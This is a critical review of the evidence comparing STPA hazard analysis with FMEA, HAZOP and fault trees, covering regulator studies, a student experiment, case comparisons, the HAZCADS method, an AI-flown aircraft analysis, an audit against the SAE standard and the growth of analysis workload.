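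The 737 MAX question concerns two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people after flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The participants discussed the accidents, how the flaws had escaped notice and how STPA related to them. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the discussion overran and some people could not attend all of it, which helps to explain the blank answers. By then everyone knew what had gone wrong, so the 69% figure reflects opinions formed with hindsight.

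The participants said that manufacturers have little reason to show their agencies what a new method finds, because the findings could delay certification and raise concerns that regulators would otherwise not examine. If they are right, some of the best evidence for or against STPA is in unpublished company files.

About 70 other FAA staff had attended three earlier classes that included STPA, and they also thought the agency would benefit from it. One was "not sure how an oversight org would use directly", since regulators usually review analyses rather than perform them.

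### No parallel group

Both studies compared the participants' findings with analyses that other people had done during the original development or review. Those analysts had to cover a whole system and had no particular reason to suspect a flaw. The participants had a short description, a narrower task, a fresh perspective and an STPA expert nearby, and the organisers had chosen systems with a known flaw. Any of these could have helped the participants, whatever method they used.

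To separate the effect of STPA from other factors, the organisers would have needed a parallel group using HAZOP or fault trees on the same description, with equal time and an equally good leader. The NRC study already assigned people to groups at random, so the organisers could have made this comparison by giving half the groups a HAZOP leader.

The surveys have a similar weakness. Participants learned STPA from its advocates, saw it find flaws that others had missed, and then gave their opinions of it. In the aviation study, they had at least written the questions before they reviewed the method. But the questions on the slides cover only what STPA would add, not what it might miss. STPA could overlook hazards that an FMEA finds even if every participant answered yes, so the survey can't support the "superset" claim. Thomas had a stake in the outcome of both studies, and Van Houdt, his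 FAA co-author, was one of the aviation project's two sponsors.

Still, the exercises are better evidence than the opinions. The participants did not know about the flaws beforehand, had only brief training, and in many cases had worked with the existing processes for years. If several such groups can find a dangerous flaw that the original engineers and reviewers missed, a short STPA is worth doing as a second look at a design. It is not yet known whether a short HAZOP would be as useful.

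### The missing probabilities

US nuclear regulators assess risk by asking what can go wrong, what the consequences are, and how likely it is. STPA addresses the first two questions but produces no probability, which a regulator may need to decide whether a risk is low enough or which of two risks to reduce first. In the technical report *Hazard Analysis*, NRC engineer Rebstock (2022) calls modern hazard analysis "a qualitative tool" and adds that nobody can prove such an analysis complete. He nevertheless thinks it may be the only way to get adequate assurance about digital systems that are more than trivially complex.

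Leveson replies that PRA's numbers are often worthless. Engineers can measure how fast bearings wear out, but a design error in software has no such rate. In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, she argues that PRA also fails for new designs and for human error in complex systems, and that it requires failures to be independent. She cites two evaluations, from the 1980s and 2002, in which PRA results varied by three to four orders of magnitude, so one team could expect an accident every thousand years and another every million.

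She adds that every accident she has seen had a PRA showing that it could not happen. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who studies accidents rarely sees the PRAs of systems that ran safely. Thomas, who is more moderate, told the NRC session that a probabilistic assessment is "uniquely positioned to give you a good answer" for some decisions, but gives no answer or exactly the wrong one for others.

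The industrial cooling system shows how both sides can be right. Engineers have to identify an event before they can estimate its frequency, but the estimate is still useful once they have. The system's fault tree predicted one needless shutdown in 757 years, when routine maintenance was going to cause one every nine months. The estimate was wrong because the analysts had not considered both pumps running together. Once that event is identified, its frequency is easy to work out from the maintenance schedule.

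In a forum on STPA and PRA during the 2021 study, NRC staff similarly called the two methods complementary. They noted that PRA usually represents a plant in a typical state and treats software very simply, and that STPA could add causes missing from PRA. But they also noted that PRA had identified design problems in the past, so it would be incorrect to say that it can't.

### Putting STPA findings into a fault tree

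HAZCADS (Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems) combines STPA with fault tree analysis. Sandia National Laboratories developed the original approach and passed it to EPRI, which had earlier run the 2013 comparison of methods. Analysts carry out the first three steps of STPA, obtain or draw a conventional fault tree for the same system, and add the unsafe control actions to the tree as events (Clark and Williams, 2019, *HAZCADS*).

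Suppose a reactor has two feedwater pumps, and either is enough to cool it after a shutdown. The top event is "no feedwater after shutdown". In the conventional fault tree, this requires both basic events, pump A breaking (A) and pump B breaking (B). The only minimal cut set is {A, B}, so the design looks safe against any single fault.

STPA then identifies an unsafe control action, "controller does not command more pump speed after shutdown". Each pump has its own controller, but both run the same software with the same mistaken rule. The analyst therefore adds one shared event, C, to both branches:

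(A or C) and (B or C) = (A and B) or C

The minimal cut sets are now {A, B} and {C}. Even without a probability for C, the tree shows that this single design error defeats both pumps. The analyst can set C to "true" and then to "false" to see how much the result depends on it. If each pump has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking, independently of the other, the chance that both break is 1 in 10,000. C would matter more than both pumps breaking independently if its probability exceeded 1 in 10,000. Even if nobody can estimate that probability, a regulator can ask whether anyone would confidently claim that it is lower than 1 in 10,000.

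Clark and Williams report similar results from a real feedwater control system, where the method revealed several common causes affecting the controllers of two steam generators. They also write that HAZCADS had so far always uncovered the root cause when analysts tried it on plant systems with known problems. They don't say how many trials there were, and the claim appears on a slide headed "Sales Pitch".

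HAZCADS leaves out STPA's fourth step, the loss scenarios, because that step can take a lot of effort, and EPRI's wider process covers it in separate digital analyses. In the cooling system, however, a team that put the unsafe shutdown command into a fault tree and stopped there would know the command was dangerous but not that the maintenance schedule was about to trigger it.

### Autonomy and an AI-flown aircraft

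The aviation survey's evidence on autonomy is only opinion, and the question was leading. It began by stating that autonomy, AI and electric vertical take-off aircraft are "well known to present new challenges" beyond today's safety processes, which encouraged the 87% who saw a new capability to say yes.

The US Air Force has used STPA on an aircraft flown by AI. In July 2023 its 40th Flight Test Squadron flew an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, under the control of neural networks that had learned to fly by trial and error in simulation. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the STPA work done before the flight test, which took three sessions of four, five and two days, including training. The analysts treated the AI as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safeguards around it would be adequate.

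They found three problems:

- Limiters cut back any single command that was too large, but they did not block dangerous combinations of commands. They also took no account of earlier commands, so the AI could have made the aircraft swing more and more widely.
- An automatic cut-off disabled the AI outside set limits of height and speed. The testers could not easily change those limits, so they could test the cut-off only by flying the aircraft to the real ones.
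- The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the AI was doing. The display could show "autonomy mode" when the AI was not in control.

Some of the fixes were "band-aids" because the design was already final. Bowers and Thomas recommend using STPA earlier, during design. All three problems concern the equipment and people around the neural network. The black-box approach made the analysis manageable, but it meant skipping much of STPA's fourth step, because a neural network has no readable process model.

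Bowers and Thomas conclude that STPA was effective at finding new hazards and gaps, and that it need not be the only method used. They did not compare it with another method. A HAZOP team applying the guide words "more" or "other than" to the intended command might have noticed the weakness in the limiters, and a pilot reviewing the display might have noticed the missing indication.

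## Comparisons by other researchers, and the objections about subjectivity and scale

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues pointed out that people who had developed STPA had taken part in the earlier comparisons of it with methods such as FMEA. Their study is one of a few from outside MIT. These studies are small, but they give some idea of whether the older methods find anything that STPA misses.

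### An experiment with students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis. They divided the students at random into three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS. This produced nine reports, three for each method. For each task, the group had two hours of training and then two hours for the analysis. The students did not know the hypotheses.

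Each group had to list safety requirements for the software. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated each method's share of all the requirements reported and of the different types of requirement, such as those about missing input or wrong output.

| Average | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types | 40% | 63% | 70% |
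| Minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA was significantly more effective than FMEA (p = 0.021) and fault tree analysis (p = 0.001), but it also took significantly longer than either. The students rated all three methods about equally easy to use and understand. They rated STPA as more applicable to software than FMEA (p = 0.003), although according to the paper's abstract there was no difference in applicability.

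The STPA groups took 23% longer than the FMEA groups and produced a 36% larger share of the requirements, so they were slightly more productive per minute. But they used nearly all of the two hours and might have gone on longer. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) repeats Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA takes less time and fewer resources than traditional methods, but the Stuttgart timings don't support that claim for beginners.

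Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that their 21 students were a small sample and may not be representative of professionals. The choice of measure probably helped STPA too. Negating an unsafe control action gives a requirement directly, whereas an FMEA or a fault tree gives a list of failures that the students still had to turn into requirements. The researchers do not describe checking whether the requirements were correct or important. Their group was also not entirely neutral, since one of the three people who piloted the experiment was developing software for STPA in the group.

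The experiment can't show whether STPA found everything the other methods found. The three average shares of requirements add up to 100%, which suggests that the researchers combined the three lists without removing duplicates, since it's hard to believe that no two methods ever produced the same requirement. Without a count of duplicates, we can't tell how much of the FMEA list was also in the STPA list. The STPA groups missed about three in ten types of requirement, but some of those types may have come up only in the analysis of a different system.

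### FMEA and STPA on a car's automatic brakes

Sulaman and colleagues did count the overlap. The system they analysed warns a driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. Sulaman had analysed it with STPA in an earlier study. Beer, who had 20 years of industry experience, then carried out an FMEA from the same documents without seeing the STPA results. Both took as long as they needed, and they estimated that the two analyses took about the same time.

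The FMEA identified 21 hazards and STPA identified 22. (Most of these are failures or faulty signals, and not hazards in the sense of a dangerous state of the whole system.) The article's text says that 13 hazards were common to both methods, 9 were unique to STPA and 8 were unique to FMEA. Its table of matches gives a different figure for STPA. Two of the STPA hazards are broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each, so 11 STPA hazards correspond to 13 from the FMEA. That leaves 11 that only STPA found, and the article's percentages fit this number:

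| Kind of hazard | Only STPA (11) | Only FMEA (8) | Both (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component interaction | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Software | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Component failure | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| System | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some hazards are of more than one kind. The numbers are small, but for component interaction the difference is in the direction Thomas would predict. FMEA did well on software, where he expects it to be weak. STPA gave more detailed causes, particularly for late or missing signals. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that STPA and FMEA complemented each other.

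At face value, the eight hazards that only the FMEA found refute the superset claim. One of them, a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, tied for the highest risk score in the FMEA. However, some of the eight look like STPA findings worded differently. The FMEA-only list includes "erroneous radar and camera", and the STPA-only list includes incorrect input from the object detection system, with malfunctioning cameras and radar among its causes. The manual braking failure also resembles an STPA hazard, a missing signal to apply the brakes, which the researchers had matched with frequent restarts of the system.

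The true number is therefore probably lower than eight, but it isn't zero, because the FMEA included an attacker who impersonates a measuring device and nothing in the STPA results corresponds to that. A defender of STPA could reply that this is a security threat and that the STPA was about safety.

### A reactor shutdown system and a Finnish review

The results from the Darlington nuclear plant in Ontario are more favourable to the superset claim. Song (2012) applied STPA to one function of the plant's computerised shutdown system, which stops the reactor when its power rises above a set point. The plant's owner had analysed the same function with FMEA years earlier. Song's study, *Applying System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) to Hazard Analysis*, was a master's thesis at McMaster University, supervised by Alan Wassyng, who later sat on the NRC panel.

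With STPA, Song found everything in the FMEA and more, including causes involving operators and interactions between components. But the additional findings were "not significant" and did not change the conclusions of the original analysis. Other safety studies of the plant had already covered them. The original FMEA is confidential, so outsiders can't check the comparison, and Song had too little documentation to complete some parts of the STPA. The case suggests that STPA adds less when a system has already been through several kinds of analysis.

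Teikari (2014) reviewed fault tree analysis, FMEA, HAZOP and STPA for the Finnish research institute VTT in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*. Teikari thought STPA should in theory find everything that HAZOP and FMEA find, and cited a joint MIT and Japanese space agency study of an uncrewed cargo spacecraft. In that study, STPA identified all the causes in the existing fault trees and others, such as delayed feedback. STPA's developers also took part in that study.

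Teikari had practical reservations about STPA. It needs a lot of information about the system and can take a long time. A HAZOP team can manage with one experienced leader, but Teikari thought that everyone on an STPA team needed substantial expertise in the method. Teikari also noted that few people other than Leveson and her students had reported using STPA, though companies and regulators have since used it widely.

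### Different analysts, different diagrams

Teikari also warned that inexperienced analysts may find it hard to draw the control structure. Song added that people who understand the system differently may draw it differently, and may then identify different hazards.

Suppose two teams analyse the doors of a train. The first draws a diagram of the door controller, the doors and their sensors. The second also includes the traction controller, which sets the train moving. Both teams will find the unsafe control action "door controller provides open command when train is moving". Only the second will find "traction controller provides start command when doors are open", because the first team's diagram has no start command. Going through every command is thorough, but it covers only the commands the team has drawn.

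Fault trees have a similar weakness. Thomas objects that they come with no standard model of the system, so each analyst works from a mental picture that nobody else can check. A control structure is at least written down, so a reviewer may notice that the traction controller is missing.

None of the studies described here had two teams apply STPA separately to the same system and then measured how far their full lists of causes agreed. Seven teams found the same flaw in the industrial cooling system, and Thomas reported consistent results from the larger NRC groups, but teams can agree on one flaw and differ on everything else. Agreement would be easy to measure. If each team listed 40 causes and 25 were on both lists, the teams would agree on 25 of 55 causes, or 45%. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many causes both teams missed. The second team found 25 of the first team's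 40 causes, or 62.5%. If its 40 causes were also 62.5% of all the causes, there would be 64 in total, including nine that neither team found. The real number would probably be higher, since both teams tend to find the obvious causes.

### Fixed parts, facilitators and a standard

In his 2013 thesis, Thomas conceded that people had so far applied STPA in an "ad-hoc" way, and he proposed a formal structure for it. He took the four required parts of an unsafe control action and broke the last one, the context, down into variables with a limited set of values. A computer can list every combination, and the engineers only have to strike out the harmless ones. For a command to open train doors, Thomas gives this example:

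| Train motion | Emergency | Position | Is opening the doors hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Either | Either | Yes |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | No |
| Stopped | No | Not at platform | Yes |
| Stopped | No | At platform | No |

The three variables have two values each, which makes eight contexts, and the four rows cover them all. Two teams that start with the same variables will therefore consider the same contexts. Software can also detect conflicts, such as one requirement calling for a command in a context where another forbids it.

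The engineers still have to choose the variables and judge the rows. When Thomas considers what happens if the controller does not open the doors, he adds a variable for whether somebody is standing in the doorway. Without that variable, the table would omit the case of a person trapped in the doors, and keeping them closed at a platform would look harmless. The first row of the table also involves a judgement, since passengers may need to escape from a fire while the train is moving. Thomas assumes that they can walk to the next carriage.

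Another safeguard is the facilitator, an experienced practitioner who guides the team and reviews its work. Thomas (2024) writes in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. Sulaman and colleagues, by contrast, called STPA a simple method that does not require much experience. A good facilitator may well make results more consistent, but the results then depend on the facilitator.

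The engineering standards body SAE published a standard for STPA, J3307, in March 2025. According to *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026), a task force of industry practitioners wrote the standard, which defines what an organisation must do to claim it has carried out an STPA. Customers can require compliance in their contracts.

### An audit of a struggling project

Thomas and Young used the standard to audit a government-funded project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system. The engineers were talented, but the project was not producing the results its sponsor expected. The sponsor had to decide whether to continue, change course or pause.

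The auditors reviewed the project's documents, interviewed staff and scored the work on 70 items, from 0 for "not addressed" to 3 for "fully addressed". Two items did not apply, 57 scored 0, ten scored 1 and one scored 2, so the project received 12 of a possible 204 points. Thomas and Young concluded that the team had used STPA's vocabulary without doing most of the work. They blamed the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training and a plan for carrying out and reviewing the analysis. Without the standard, they said, people might have concluded that "STPA doesn't work".

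The auditors acknowledge that the standard did not exist until March 2025, so the team had no such list to follow for much of the project, although the *Handbook* had described the four steps since 2018. Thomas and Young also have an interest in the verdict, because Young created a version of STPA for security and both recommend more training, certification and facilitation, which STPA experts provide. Their explanation is still plausible given such low scores. The project is poor evidence about what a proper STPA can find, but it counts against the idea that capable engineers can easily learn the method by themselves.

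If supporters credit STPA with every success and blame the team for every failure, no result can count against the method. Scoring each analysis against a fixed standard can avoid this problem, provided that somebody does the scoring before anyone knows how the analysis turned out. If a team with a high score missed a hazard that an FMEA or HAZOP team found, that would be evidence against STPA. Engineers would also have to check the quality of an analysis done with an older method, such as FMEA, before blaming the method for what it missed.

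An STPA expert could fairly criticise Sulaman's STPA of the automatic brakes, because at least five of its 14 "commands" are sensor readings or status signals, which STPA normally treats as feedback, and many entries give no context. The STPA might therefore have missed the hazards that only the FMEA found because it was done poorly. But a critic who already knows the result can find faults in almost any analysis, so a score assigned before the results were known would be more convincing.

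Compliance also doesn't guarantee a good analysis, because a team could complete every required step with a control structure that leaves out an important controller. Thomas and Young present no evidence that projects with higher scores find more hazards.

### How the work multiplies

Listing contexts with software makes STPA more consistent, but the lists grow quickly. If the safety of a command depends on five conditions with three possible values each, there are 3⁵ = 243 contexts, and a sixth such condition would triple that number. Analysts have to consider both giving and withholding the command in each context, which makes 486 cases with five conditions. Ten such commands make 4,860 cases, and at one minute per case the team would need 81 hours before it began to look for causes.

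In practice, many contexts can be combined into one. Opening the doors while the train is moving is hazardous whatever the other conditions are. In the larger example, if one value of a condition determined the answer in this way, a single row would replace 81 of the 243 contexts.

The loss scenarios add to the work. Crombie (2025) describes an STPA of a language-processing system that produced 69 scenarios for unsafe control actions and another 86 in which a command was not properly carried out or the controlled process went wrong. The analysts proposed more than 100 remedies, which is a manageable number, but somebody has to decide which to adopt, and STPA has no step for ranking them. FMEA has a ranking step that uses the risk priority number, which multiplies scores for severity, probability and difficulty of detection.

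STPA's developers reply that analysts should begin with a broad description and add detail only where they need it. Sulaman and colleagues recount the argument: an FMEA starts from all the possible failures, whereas an STPA analyst can stop looking for causes once there is an effective remedy. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, turns this into a procedure. For each unsafe control action, the team first writes four broad scenarios. If the action is that the controller of the Mars Polar Lander shuts off the engines in the air, they are:

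1. The controller has correct information that the lander is in the air, and shuts off the engines anyway.
2. The controller receives information that wrongly indicates a landing.
3. The controller does not give the command, but the engines receive it, perhaps from another controller.
4. The engines receive no such command but stop anyway.

The actual accident was of the second kind. The team looks for remedies to the broad scenarios before it lists detailed causes. For example, a mechanical lock that keeps the engines running until the lander touches the ground could deal with many causes. Each unsafe control action has four broad scenarios, so their number is predictable.

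Thomas lists 14 applications and reports that in every one the new procedure found critical scenarios that had "previously" escaped notice. He does not specify whether earlier STPA analyses or other methods had missed them. If earlier STPA analyses had, then STPA as then practised was less complete than its supporters claimed. He also says that the procedure is more repeatable and handles very complex systems better, but gives no measurements. The disadvantages he lists include more rules and longer training, and he says it is unclear whether the analysis itself takes longer.

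The older methods are not quick. Thomas and Van Houdt report that aviation experts in the FAA's study called the approaches regulators now require "heavy and burdensome" for industry. The experts hoped that methods like STPA would reduce the cost, but this saving had not been measured.

Analysts who start broadly must also decide when to stop. Thomas criticises fault tree analysis for having no rule about this, and says that analysts often stop when the causes become too complex or are no longer obvious. Stopping at a remedy is a better rule, but only if the remedy is effective. The new controller of the industrial cooling system was meant as a remedy, but it introduced the flaw with the two pumps.
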